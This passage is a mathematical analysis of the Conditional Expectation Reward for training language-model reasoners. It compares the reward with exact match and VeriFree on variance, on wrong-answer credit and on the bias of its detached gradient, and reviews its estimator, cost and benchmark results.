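Under conditions that Roy and colleagues set out and the example meets, repeated redraws remove all dependence on the starting answer. Every answer then gets a reward of 0.4, the constant reward discussed at the start under value equivalence. Each row of the table is value-equivalent to exact match. CER is one step along the path from exact match to this constant reward, which contains no information about the answer, so neither CER's correct mean nor its low variance is enough to show that it is a good reward.

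### Three rewards in order of variance

Exact match, VeriFree and CER are related by two rounds of averaging. VeriFree's reward is the average of the exact-match reward over the answers that can follow a solution. CER is the average of VeriFree's reward over the solutions that can precede an answer. The order matters because the answer alone determines whether there is an exact match. Grouping the exact-match rewards by answer first and averaging within each group would leave the ones and zeros unchanged.

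| Solution | Answer | Probability | Exact match | VeriFree | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a* | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| s1 | b | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| s2 | a* | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| s2 | c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean | | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Variance | | | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.028 |

Each round of averaging preserves the mean, which is the shortest proof of value equivalence. The law of total variance shows how much variation each round removes:

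Var(exact match) = E_s[ Var(exact match | s) ] + Var(VeriFree), or 0.24 = 0.20 + 0.04

Var(VeriFree) = E_a[ Var(VeriFree | a) ] + Var(CER), or 0.04 = 0.012 + 0.028

As before, the term that drops out can't be negative, so under every policy

Var(CER) ≤ Var(VeriFree) ≤ Var(exact match)

In the example, the whole 0.012 comes from a*, the only answer that can follow both solutions. If all the solutions that lead to an answer have the same VeriFree reward, CER has the same variance as VeriFree. If every solution completely determines its answer, all three rewards are the same.

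This ordering applies only to the rewards and does not guarantee less noisy updates, whereas Zhou and colleagues proved their variance theorem for gradient estimates.

### The reward for a correct answer

To find CER's reward for a correct answer, write v(s) for VeriFree's reward π(a*|s, q) and m for its average, the exact-match probability. By Bayes' rule, the answer-conditioned distribution for the reference answer is

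π(s|q, a*) = π(s|q) · v(s) / m

Conditioning on the correct answer makes each solution more or less likely in proportion to its VeriFree reward. In the running example, s1 has a weight of 0.75 and s2 a weight of 0.25, as before. Averaging v(s) with these weights gives

ρ(a*, a*) = Σ_s π(s|q) · v(s)² / m = E_s[ v(s)² ] / m

The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so

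ρ(a*, a*) = (Var(v) + m²) / m = m + Var(v) / m

A variance can't be negative, so ρ(a*, a*) ≥ m. In the example, the reward is 0.4 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.5.

Xiao and colleagues prove the inequality and describe it as an amplification effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, derive the exact excess, Var(v)/m, as part of a method for training models to write shorter solutions. They sample some solutions with the reference answer in the prompt, keep those that also make the answer more likely than usual when the prompt omits it, and train the model to imitate the best ones. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 54.2%, and it used 44% fewer tokens. This suggests that solutions conditioned on the correct answer are useful for training, although a prompt containing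 the answer only approximates the distribution in the proof.

The same effect explains why passengers wait longer for buses than the timetable suggests. If the gaps between buses alternate between 30 and 10 minutes, the average gap is 20 minutes. But a passenger who arrives at a random moment lands in a 30-minute gap three times out of four, so the average gap that passengers experience is 25 minutes. In the running example, correct answers come after s1 three times out of four for the same reason. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) calls this effect size bias and gives a general lemma that learning an event happened shifts the distribution of its earlier probability in exactly this way. The shift affects more than the average, because for any threshold, the share of solutions with v(s) above it is at least as high among correct responses as among all responses.

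Size bias also means that solutions with no chance of producing a* don't affect ρ(a*, a*). Suppose the policy spends 90% of its attempts on a third solution that never leads to a*, and divides the rest equally between s1 and s2. The exact-match probability falls from 0.4 to 0.04, but three quarters of the correct answers still come from s1, so ρ(a*, a*) is still 0.5. The reward for a correct answer measures how reliably the solutions behind it produce a*, but gives little information about how often the policy finds those solutions. On a hard question, this reward can be many times the exact-match probability.

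Equality, ρ(a*, a*) = m, holds only if the variance is zero, meaning that every solution the policy can write gives the reference answer the same probability. Every answer, right or wrong, then gets the reward m, because averaging that probability over any set of solutions gives m.

### The reward for a wrong answer

A correct answer gets at most 1 under CER, and usually less. Since the average reward over all answers is the same as under exact match, wrong answers must receive enough reward to make up the difference.

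| Answer | Probability | Contribution under exact match | Contribution under CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| a* | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| b | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Half of the expected reward in the example comes from wrong answers. In general, correct answers contribute E_s[v(s)²] and all the others together contribute

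E_s[ v(s) · (1 − v(s)) ]

VeriFree divides its reward between right and wrong answers in the same proportions, because averaging within each answer moves no reward from one answer to another. The amount that goes to wrong answers, 0.20, equals the variance that VeriFree removes from exact match, because v(s) · (1 − v(s)) is the variance of a 0-or-1 reward once we know the solution. VeriFree removes this variance by taking some reward from samples that happened to draw the right answer and giving it to samples that did not.

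How much a particular wrong answer receives depends on a covariance:

ρ(a, a*) = m + Cov( π(a|s, q), v(s) ) / π(a|q)

The covariance is positive if solutions that make a more likely also tend to make a* more likely. When a = a*, the covariance is a variance, and the formula reduces to the one for correct answers.

| Answer | Covariance | Probability of the answer | Covariance / probability | CER |
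|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | 0.04 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.04 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| c | −0.08 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The covariances add up to zero, as they must for the average to equal m. a* and b have equal covariances, but b scores higher because it is half as common as a*. A rare mistake at the end of a good solution can therefore receive a higher reward than the correct answer. If c is a paraphrase of a*, as in the earlier variation, CER gives it the lowest reward. This is because c never follows the same solution as b, and the only solution it shares with a* is s2, which rarely leads to the exact reference string.

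Xiao and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the reference answer scores at least as well as the average answer. Wrong answers as a group do score lower. Dividing their contribution by their probability gives an average reward of 0.20/0.6 = 0.33 in the example, compared with 0.5 for a*. The general formula for this gap is

average reward if correct − average reward if wrong = Var(v) / ( m · (1 − m) )

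where "correct" means an exact match. The denominator is the variance of the exact-match reward, so the gap is VeriFree's variance as a share of exact match's variance, here 0.04/0.24 = 0.17. Under exact match itself, the gap is always 1. CER and VeriFree come close to that only when the solution practically decides whether the answer will match the reference.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

CER is an average of probabilities, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the policy has no chance of giving the reference answer a* after any of the solutions that could have led to a. This can happen only if a differs from a*, because the policy gives a* a positive probability after any solution that could have led to it.

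CER is 1 if the policy is certain to give the reference answer a* after every solution that could have led to a. The answer a must then be a*. If it were a different string, it would have positive probability after those solutions, and the probability of a* would be below 1. A correct answer still gets less than 1 if any solution that could have led to it could also lead to another answer. The reported CER of 0.752 for the correct answer 14 means that about a quarter of redraws would give a different answer.

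A wrong answer's reward is always below 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. Suppose that after one particular solution, the policy gives a* with probability 0.99 and a misprint of a* with probability 0.01. If the misprint never occurs after any other solution, its reward is 0.99. Xiao and colleagues intend CER to give partial credit, and in this case an answer that a user would find wrong gets nearly full credit because of the solution that precedes it.

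Language models normally assign every string a nonzero probability, so rewards of exactly 0 or 1 rarely occur except through rounding, but small rewards are common. CER is an average of v(s), so it can't exceed the largest v(s) among the solutions that produce an answer. If VeriFree's reward for a long reference answer never exceeds 0.005, no answer can get a CER reward above 0.005, even an exact copy of the reference.

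### Long solutions and the equality case

A policy never gives the reference answer exactly the same probability after every solution, but it may come close. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the reward v(s) varied less as solutions grew longer on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, both overall and among solutions to the same question. The rewards for solutions ending in right and wrong answers also moved closer together.

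The formula for the gap connects these two observations, because it implies that if v(s) varies less while the success rate stays about the same, the average rewards for right and wrong answers must move closer together. CER varies no more than VeriFree's reward, so it does not avoid this problem.

Kao and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. They split the log of v(s) into a part that depends only on the solution's length and a remainder that depends on its content. If the model's average uncertainty per token eventually stops rising, the length-dependent part becomes nearly equal for most pairs of solutions with similar lengths. Their proof assumes that the remainders become nearly equal too. For two solutions of the same length, the remainders account for the entire difference in reward, so assuming they are nearly equal comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the measurements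 are better evidence than the theorem.

The reward is less clearly at fault. If v(s) is the same after every solution, then all the solutions are equally likely to lead to the reference string, and chance determines whether a given response matches it. Exact match would still give some responses 1 and others 0, but these differences would not identify better solutions. A reward based on the quality of the reasoning might identify them.

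Kao and colleagues respond with RLCPR, which selects questions that are less likely to produce near-identical rewards and penalises unnecessarily long solutions when rewards are close together. It beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 points. RLPR already drops groups with nearly equal rewards, but only after the policy has used computation to generate them.

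## Why equal expected value does not mean equal training

Xiao and colleagues prove that CER has the same expected value as exact match, but they detach the reward during training, so the update isn't the gradient of expected CER. They write the two as approximately equal and say that detaching the reward keeps learning stable, but they don't discuss what the update leaves out.

### The missing term

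CER depends on the policy, so the gradient of its average has two terms:

∇E[ρ(a, a*)] = E[ ρ(a, a*) · ∇ log π(s, a|q) ] + E[ ∇ρ(a, a*) ]

The left-hand side equals the exact-match gradient because expected CER and the exact-match probability are the same function of the parameters. CER training uses only the first term on the right.

The calculations below apply the split to the running example, in which a*, b and c have CER rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The CER paper does not include these calculations.

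| Solution and answer | Probability × reward | s1 against s2 | a* against b, after s1 | a* against c, after s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a* | 0.15 | +0.075 | +0.060 | 0 |
| s1, b | 0.12 | +0.060 | −0.072 | 0 |
| s2, a* | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0 | +0.040 |
| s2, c | 0.08 | −0.040 | 0 | −0.016 |
| Detached update (sum of the above) | | +0.070 | −0.012 | +0.024 |
| Missing term, E[∇ρ] | | +0.030 | +0.132 | +0.056 |
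| Exact-match gradient | | +0.100 | +0.120 | +0.080 |

The detached update still favours s1, the better solution, but less strongly than exact match does. The average CER is 0.54 after s1 and 0.26 after s2, a difference of 0.28, while the chance of matching the reference differs by 0.40. After s2, the update favours a* over c less than a third as strongly as exact match does.

After s1, it has the wrong sign and makes the reference answer less likely.

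### How a wrong answer comes to beat the right one

The wrong answer b gets a higher reward than a* because b follows only s1, the better solution. This makes b better evidence that the policy wrote s1, and CER rewards that evidence. But once the policy has written s1, the evidence is no longer useful, because the only remaining choice is between a* and b, and the reward favours b.

RLOO doesn't correct this, because subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged.

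The effect gets worse as training continues. Suppose the program takes many small steps along the expected detached update and recomputes the rewards after each one. The reward for b always equals the success rate of s1. The reward for a* is a weighted average of the success rates of both solutions, so it stays below the reward for b as long as s1 is the better solution. The update therefore keeps making a* less likely after s1 and, for the opposite reason, more likely after s2.

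The exact-match probability first rises from 0.40 to about 0.49, because the policy writes s1 more often. It then falls, because s1 leads to a* less often, and settles at about 0.42. There, a* is equally likely after both solutions, every answer earns the same reward, and training stops. Training on exact match would have kept raising the probability towards 1.

The example is unfavorable to CER because each wrong answer follows only one solution. If the policy instead gives the same wrong answer, b, after both solutions, CER gives 0.5 to a* and 0.33 to b, and each entry of the detached update is exactly one sixth of the exact-match gradient. In general, if there are only two possible answers, CER is the exact-match reward scaled down by a constant factor and shifted by another constant. The factor is the difference between the average CER for right and wrong answers, here 0.17. The detached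 CER update therefore has the same direction as the exact-match gradient but is smaller.

The sign can't reverse on a yes-or-no question if the policy writes only "yes" or "no", because a reversal requires at least two wrong answers, one of which comes mainly from the better solutions.

### Two limiting cases

In the first limiting case, every solution completely determines its answer. CER then equals exact match on every sample, so the missing term is zero and the two updates are identical.

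Near this limit, the sign is still reversed but has little effect. If a* follows s1 with probability 0.99 and s2 with probability 0.01, the three entries of the detached update are 0.240, −0.00005 and 0.0048, compared with 0.245, 0.005 and 0.005 for exact match. Almost all the training consists of choosing between solutions, and CER does that nearly as well as exact match.

In the second limiting case, all solutions lead to the same distribution of answers. Every answer then earns the same reward under CER, so the policy learns nothing. Exact match still makes a* more likely after whichever solution the policy wrote. If a* has probability 0.4 after both solutions in the example, the exact-match gradient is 0, 0.12 and 0.12, and all of it comes from the term that CER training drops. VeriFree keeps its reference-answer term, so it would also learn in this case.

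The detached update in the running example ends in this second case. A policy that has stopped reasoning is also in this case, because a solution that is always the same few tokens contains no information about the answer.

### Where trained reasoning models lie

A policy is near the first case only if its answer is mostly settled by the time it finishes its solution. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports something close to this in models that answer questions about images. Across four datasets, written reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made the probability of the answer tokens worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning tended to settle on a conclusion before the final answer began, which made that answer highly predictable whether or not it was right. In one example, a model's confidence in "3 inches" rose sharply as its reasoning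 converged on that answer, although the correct answer was 2.

The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in its ordinary counterpart. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable indicator. This also fits the first case, in which the policy's solution varies by chance but the solution determines the answer.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) measured how models settle on an answer by stopping sixteen open models every 16 tokens during their reasoning and sampling 16 continuations from each point. Instruction-tuned models spread their continuations over fewer answers than their base versions did, and settled on one earlier. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, had the opposite effect. These comparisons suggest that CER training starts some distance from the first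 case, because Xiao and colleagues train base models at temperature 1.0, whereas the study's default was 0.7.

The study also reduced each answer to a standard label before counting, so a model could count as committed to an answer while its wording still varied. Xiao and colleagues' policy had mostly settled on "no" for the question about quantum physics but used ten different wordings. Kao and colleagues found that longer solutions make the reference answer more nearly equally likely, which is some evidence of movement towards the second case.

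For short answers with one standard form, a trained reasoning model is therefore probably close enough to the first case that detaching the reward does little harm. Free-form answers, for which Xiao and colleagues designed CER, are probably further from that case. Measuring the missing term during CER training would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

### Other rewards that depend on the policy

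Detaching a reward is sometimes harmless. Many training programs penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy π_0 by subtracting a multiple of log( π(s, a|q) / π_0(s, a|q) ) from the reward. This penalty depends on the policy, but the gradient of the log ratio is ∇ log π(s, a|q), which averages to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the detached update is therefore the whole gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) likewise finds that this penalty gives an unbiased gradient when it is part of the reward and a biased one when it is part of the loss.

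Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier papers on learning from human feedback to support detaching CER. In those papers, the part of the reward that depends on the policy is this same penalty. The precedent doesn't apply to CER, because CER's gradient, unlike the penalty's, doesn't average to zero.

Tang and Munos focused mainly on the opposite mistake, which they found in several open-source projects. These projects differentiate an estimate of the penalty directly, which keeps the second term but drops the first. One common estimate has the correct average value, but differentiating it trains the model toward a different policy from the intended one. CER has the same gap between value and gradient.

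Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, tested what happens without the missing term. They trained language models to grade texts on a numerical scale. The policy reasons first, and its score is the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability it gives each. The reward increases as this average gets closer to the reference score, and it includes a bonus for the log-probability of the reference score. They derived the same two-term gradient and varied the weight on the second term, where a weight of 1 gives the exact gradient. The table shows the average correlation with the reference scores on four benchmarks, multiplied by 100, for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

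| Weight on the reward's own gradient | Starting from the base model | Starting from a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 52.1 | 63.2 |
| 0 | 57.7 | 67.3 |
| 0.01 | 58.8 | 67.9 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 66.7 |

Dropping the term made little difference, although the exact gradient had the lowest prediction error when training started from the fine-tuned model, with a root-mean-square error of 0.935 against 0.980 without the term. Zhang and colleagues attribute their gains to combining a policy-dependent reward with its full gradient, but in this table the detached reward alone produces most of the improvement.

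This is only partly reassuring for CER. With a weight of 0, REAL trains the reasoning and applies no direct update to the score that follows it. CER's detached update also trains the answer, and this part of the update can have the wrong sign.

Detached CER also has no objective of its own, because its update is not the gradient of any function. If it were, the effect of the second parameter on the update's first entry would equal the effect of the first parameter on its second entry. In the running example, these rates are 0.039 and 0.003. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that another widely used update, which omits a discount factor from the policy-gradient formula, need not be the gradient of any function. On some tasks, that update leads to the worst possible policy. Leaving out part of a gradient can therefore do more than slow training down, although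 the proof doesn't cover CER.

Work on environments that react to the policy offers a closer parallel. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies training that repeatedly optimises the policy against the current rewards and then lets the rewards change in response. Under the paper's assumptions, this converges to a "performatively stable" policy, which is optimal for the rewards it brings about. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a policy is suboptimal and looks for an algorithm that finds the best policy.

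In the running example, the end point of detached CER is stable in this sense because every answer receives a reward of about 0.42, so no other policy would receive more under those rewards. However, a policy that always answered a* would have a success rate of 1.

### What value equivalence still protects

Expected CER equals the exact-match probability for every policy, however it was trained. Average CER therefore can't rise on a set of questions unless the exact-match probability rises too. In the running example, the average reward peaks at 0.49 and then falls to 0.42, so anyone watching it would know that something had gone wrong.

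This works only if the program keeps the rewards up to date. If the rewards were frozen at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the best policy would always write s1 and then b, which would earn 0.6 but never match the reference. Once the program recomputed CER for this policy, the reward for b would drop to 0, because s1 would no longer lead to a*.

Rewards for agreement without a reference answer offer no such protection. If the policy in the example always answered c, a majority vote would give it the full reward, while CER would give it 0. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, write that rewards without a ground truth tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of diversity, and that they generally can't do better than rewards based on true correctness.

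Rewarding certainty has the same weakness. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can become more certain of its answer without becoming more likely to be right. The paper also measures the correlation, as a model reasons, between its certainty and the probability it gives the reference answer. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.30 for the base version of Gemma-2-9B and 0.64 for the instruction-tuned version. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on competition algebra, the hardest of the four test sets. On those algebra problems, a reward for certainty would often have favoured wrong answers. CER averages the probability of the reference answer, so certainty about another answer earns no reward.

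The reference also determines which policy is optimal under CER, because expected CER reaches its maximum of 1 only if the policy always writes the exact reference string. For the question about quantum physics, the optimal policy writes only "No", and a policy that always gives a correct full sentence scores 0.

The detached update may favour the reference wording less than this maximum suggests. Suppose s1 leads to the reference answer "8/5" with probability 0.6 and to the equally correct "1.6" with probability 0.4, while s2 always leads to a wrong answer. CER gives 0.6 to both correct answers and 0 to the wrong one. The detached update pushes the policy towards s1 exactly as strongly as exact match does, with an entry of 0.15 for both. But exact match also pushes the policy from "1.6" towards "8/5", with an entry of 0.12, while detached CER does not, and neither would a reward for semantic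 correctness. In the running example, the same failure to distinguish between answer strings let a mistake score higher than the right answer. Whether this helps or harms therefore depends on whether the other answers that follow good solutions are paraphrases or errors.

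## Conditional Expectation Reward in training: estimator, cost and results

CER averages over every solution that could have led to an answer. A training program can't list those solutions, and it can't sample them directly, because the policy writes the solution before the answer. Bayes' rule solves this by rewriting the answer-conditioned distribution in terms of probabilities that the policy can compute in its usual order:

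π(s'|q, a) = π(s'|q) · π(a|s', q) / π(a|q)

Substituting this into the definition of CER gives a ratio of two averages over ordinary solutions:

ρ(a, a*) = E_s[ π(a|s, q) · π(a*|s, q) ] / E_s[ π(a|s, q) ]

Xiao and colleagues estimate both averages from the same M sampled solutions s_1, …, s_M:

R(a) = Σ_j π(a|s_j, q) · π(a*|s_j, q) / Σ_j π(a|s_j, q)

The estimate averages VeriFree's reward over solutions, giving more weight to those after which the policy is more likely to give the answer *a*.

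### The matrix form and its cost

The policy gradient already needs N solutions to each question, so the program can set M = N and reuse them. Let W be the table of probabilities π(a_i|s_j, q), with one row for each answer and one column for each solution. Let P be the list of VeriFree rewards π(a*|s_j, q), and let D be the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The rewards for the whole group are then

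R = D⁻¹ W P

In the running example, the earlier group of four had solutions s1, s1, s2 and s2, followed by answers a*, b, c and c. The corresponding values of P are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Answer | Weight of s1 | Weight of s1 | Weight of s2 | Weight of s2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

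These rewards match the exact CER values because half of the sampled solutions are s1, which equals the policy's probability of producing s1. In a group with three copies of s1 and one of s2, a* would get a reward of 0.56.

W has N × M entries and P has M, so computing them takes M(N + 1) scoring passes. Each pass computes the probability of a given answer after a given solution, without generating any text. With 16 solutions and 16 answers, this takes 16 × 17 = 272 passes per question.

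Identical answers have identical rows, so the program only has to compute each distinct row once. The 16 answers to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" had ten different wordings, which reduces the number of passes to 16 × 11 = 176. One of the ten is "No", the reference answer, whose row is the same as P, so 160 passes would be enough. Trivial differences limit the reduction, since two of the wordings differ only by a full stop and another wraps a plain sentence in a LaTeX text command.

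### Why an answer's own solution belongs in the average

When the program reuses the group, it scores each answer partly with the solution that produced it. Including that solution makes the estimate unbiased.

Hold the N solutions fixed and average the group's mean reward over the answers that could follow them:

(1/N) Σ_a Σ_i π(a|s_i, q) · [ Σ_j π(a|s_j, q) · P_j / Σ_k π(a|s_k, q) ]

= (1/N) Σ_a Σ_j π(a|s_j, q) · P_j

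= (1/N) Σ_j P_j

The sum over i cancels the denominator, and π(a|s_j, q) sums to 1 over all answers, which leaves the group's average VeriFree reward. The expected value of this average is the exact-match probability. Reordering the samples doesn't change their joint distribution, so each one has the same expected reward. Value equivalence therefore holds exactly for groups of any size, although Xiao and colleagues present the estimate only as an approximation.

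The same cancellation happens for each answer separately. The estimate averages exactly ρ(a, a*) over all the groups in which a sample has answer a. With groups of two in the running example, a sample with answer a* gets 0.6 if both solutions are s1, 0.5 if they differ and 0.2 if both are s2. Given that the sample's answer is a*, these cases have probabilities 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, so the average is 0.5, the true CER.

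Scoring a* with two fresh solutions would give an average of only 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45. For b, the formula would divide zero by zero whenever both fresh solutions were s2. Reusing the group is therefore more accurate than drawing the same number of new solutions, and it takes less compute.

Sharing solutions affects the RLOO baseline. Subtracting the other samples' mean reward leaves the expected update unchanged only if those rewards are independent of the sample, but CER uses each solution to score every answer in the group. In the running example with groups of four, the first entry of the expected update is 0.077 before the subtraction and 0.069 after it, compared with 0.070 for exact CER. The effect is small here and shrinks as the group grows.

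### What happens with long answers

For long answers, the estimate becomes simpler because nearly all the weight goes to the solution that produced the answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9 after that solution but 0.7 after each of the other 15 solutions. The answer's probability is then 0.12 after its own solution and 0.0008 after any other, so its own solution gets 91% of the weight. With 50 tokens, the share is above 99.9%.

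The reward is then almost exactly π(a*|s, q) for the solution that produced the answer, which is VeriFree's reward. The update still differs because CER training detaches the reward and so omits VeriFree's supervised term on the reference answer. For long free-form answers, CER with 16 solutions is therefore close to VeriFree without that term. The estimate is still correct on average, but the averaging that distinguishes CER from VeriFree has almost no effect within a single group.

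The quantum physics example shows signs of this, because the longest sentences have the sparsest rows of weights.

CER gives every correct wording in that example a positive reward, but RLOO then subtracts from each reward the average of the others. An answer with a below-average reward therefore becomes less likely, even if it is correct. The longer sentences scored lowest, so training on this group made them less likely. A judge that accepted all 16 answers would have given them equal rewards and left the policy unchanged.

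### Numerical closeness or shared solutions

The question about multiples of 7, where the answers 14, 13 and 94 got rewards of 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004, is a simpler test of what CER measures. An invented group of five solutions gives nearly the same rewards without any role for numerical distance:

| Solutions | Probability of 14 | Probability of 13 | Probability of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that leave the answer open | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
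| One that settles on 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One that settles on 94 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **CER for this answer** | **0.75** | **0.32** | **0** |

The reward for 13 is (3 × 0.25 × 0.75) / (3 × 0.25 + 1) = 0.32. If we replaced 13 throughout with 41 or a word, every reward would stay the same.

Distance can still matter indirectly, because a policy that counts the endpoints of a range inconsistently will split its probability between neighbouring numbers. Three answers to one question are too few to separate the two explanations. That would take many questions on which some wrong answers are close to the reference but come from unrelated solutions, and others are far from it but come from the same solutions as the reference.

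*RLPR* similarly argues for its own reward on the grounds that if the reference answer is 200, 199 is generally better than 1. Its reward is even less able to capture that difference, because it scores only the solution and ignores the number the policy wrote.

### Results with general training data

Xiao and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models with each reward. The general training set had about 50,000 university-level questions from the WebInstruct collection after mathematics questions were removed. Each step used 32 questions, so one pass through the data took about 1,600 steps.

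Rule+CER is the average of a rule-based reward and CER. The model-based verifier is the 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the General Reasoner project, which Zhou and colleagues also used as their baseline. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the 4B model, then for the 8B model.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
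| Before training | 62.6 / 73.9 | 40.5 / 53.1 | 10.6 / 14.6 | 8.1 / 12.3 | 42.0 / 51.9 | 21.0 / 27.0 | 30.8 / 38.9 |
| Exact match | 78.0 / 82.4 | 61.4 / 66.6 | 22.3 / 25.4 | 20.6 / 20.4 | 62.9 / 66.2 | 33.5 / 36.2 | 46.5 / 49.5 |
| Rules | 84.5 / 86.0 | 65.8 / 72.0 | 21.7 / 26.7 | 18.5 / 21.0 | 62.3 / 66.6 | 32.6 / 37.7 | 47.6 / 51.7 |
| VeriFree | 83.4 / 86.0 | 62.2 / 61.4 | 19.6 / 22.3 | 16.7 / 19.6 | 58.7 / 65.4 | 29.1 / 35.5 | 44.9 / 48.4 |
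| Model-based verifier | 84.6 / 84.8 | 64.1 / 74.1 | 21.9 / 25.0 | 17.7 / 21.7 | 63.7 / 67.3 | 34.2 / 37.7 | 47.7 / 51.8 |
| CER | 81.6 / 87.2 | 67.7 / 72.3 | 22.8 / 25.8 | 21.3 / 20.6 | 63.8 / 69.7 | 35.2 / 38.4 | 48.7 / 52.3 |
| Rule+CER | 85.6 / 85.2 | 66.6 / 76.4 | 22.5 / 23.5 | 19.9 / 20.6 | 64.1 / 71.0 | 35.2 / 38.3 | 49.0 / 52.5 |

CER has the highest average of any single reward at both sizes, but its lead is only 1.0 points at 4B and 0.5 at 8B. Half of that average comes from AMC23 and the two AIME sets, which have 100 questions in total. Xiao and colleagues averaged 16 evaluation runs on each mathematics set, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from having so few questions. The most convincing result is on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. The 8B model scored 69.7 there with CER, 2.4 points higher than with the model-based verifier.

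Even there, the paper reports only one training run per reward and no error bars. The benchmarks also don't test the free-form answers CER was meant for. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice, and the other four sets have short mathematical answers.

### Results with mathematical training data

The second training set was MATH, with about 7,500 problems and five passes through the data.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
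|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.2 / 80.0 | 57.3 / 63.4 | 17.7 / 16.5 | 15.6 / 13.5 | 46.7 / 61.4 | 24.2 / 33.5 | 40.5 / 44.7 |
| Rules | 84.2 / 86.7 | 63.1 / 70.2 | 22.9 / 26.3 | 21.5 / 22.7 | 62.5 / 65.8 | 32.2 / 35.1 | 47.7 / 51.1 |
| VeriFree | 81.5 / 85.0 | 62.7 / 68.4 | 19.8 / 22.9 | 18.1 / 20.2 | 59.9 / 62.3 | 30.9 / 32.4 | 45.5 / 48.5 |
| Model-based verifier | 83.6 / 86.0 | 63.0 / 69.4 | 19.8 / 26.7 | 19.0 / 20.6 | 58.5 / 64.3 | 30.9 / 34.9 | 45.7 / 50.3 |
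| CER | 84.1 / 87.2 | 63.6 / 70.9 | 24.8 / 23.8 | 20.0 / 23.1 | 60.8 / 64.8 | 32.1 / 35.0 | 47.6 / 50.8 |
| Rule+CER | 85.0 / 87.3 | 67.5 / 72.0 | 23.3 / 26.5 | 20.8 / 21.0 | 61.2 / 65.6 | 31.3 / 36.0 | 48.2 / 51.4 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, CER nearly matches the rule-based reward, trailing by 0.1 points at 4B and 0.3 at 8B. This is a good result for CER because a rule-based verifier also graded these benchmarks, so the rule-trained policies were scored with much the same check they had trained on.

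Rule+CER has the highest average in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Its expected reward is halfway between the exact-match probability and the probability that the rules accept the answer. A paraphrase that the rules recognise therefore receives at least half of the full reward, and an answer that they reject can still receive some reward from CER.

### Equal expected rewards, unequal scores

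CER beats exact match by 2.2 and 2.8 points on average after general training, and by 7.1 and 6.1 after mathematical training. The two rewards have the same expected value, so these gaps must come from some other difference between them. Xiao and colleagues credit CER's graded feedback, which lets the policy learn from groups without an exact match. The biased update described in the previous section might also help if it pushes the policy less toward copying the reference's wording.

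VeriFree should have the same expected update as exact match, with less variance. Its average score is 1.6 and 1.1 points lower than that of exact match after general training, and 5.0 and 3.8 points higher after mathematical training. The mathematical results are consistent with lower variance improving training, but the general results go the other way. Two methods meant to follow the same gradient can therefore differ by several points because of variance, implementation details or chance. CER's lead over exact match on general data is within that range.

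The exact-match baseline may also have had a formatting problem. The 4B model trained on MATH with exact match scored 46.7 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.5 after training with rules and 62.9 after exact-match training on general data. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA account for about half of CER's 7.1-point lead over this run. Xiao and colleagues graded both benchmarks by exact match, so an answer that gave an option's text instead of its letter would be marked wrong. They don't report how often that happened.

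### Running time and the number of solutions

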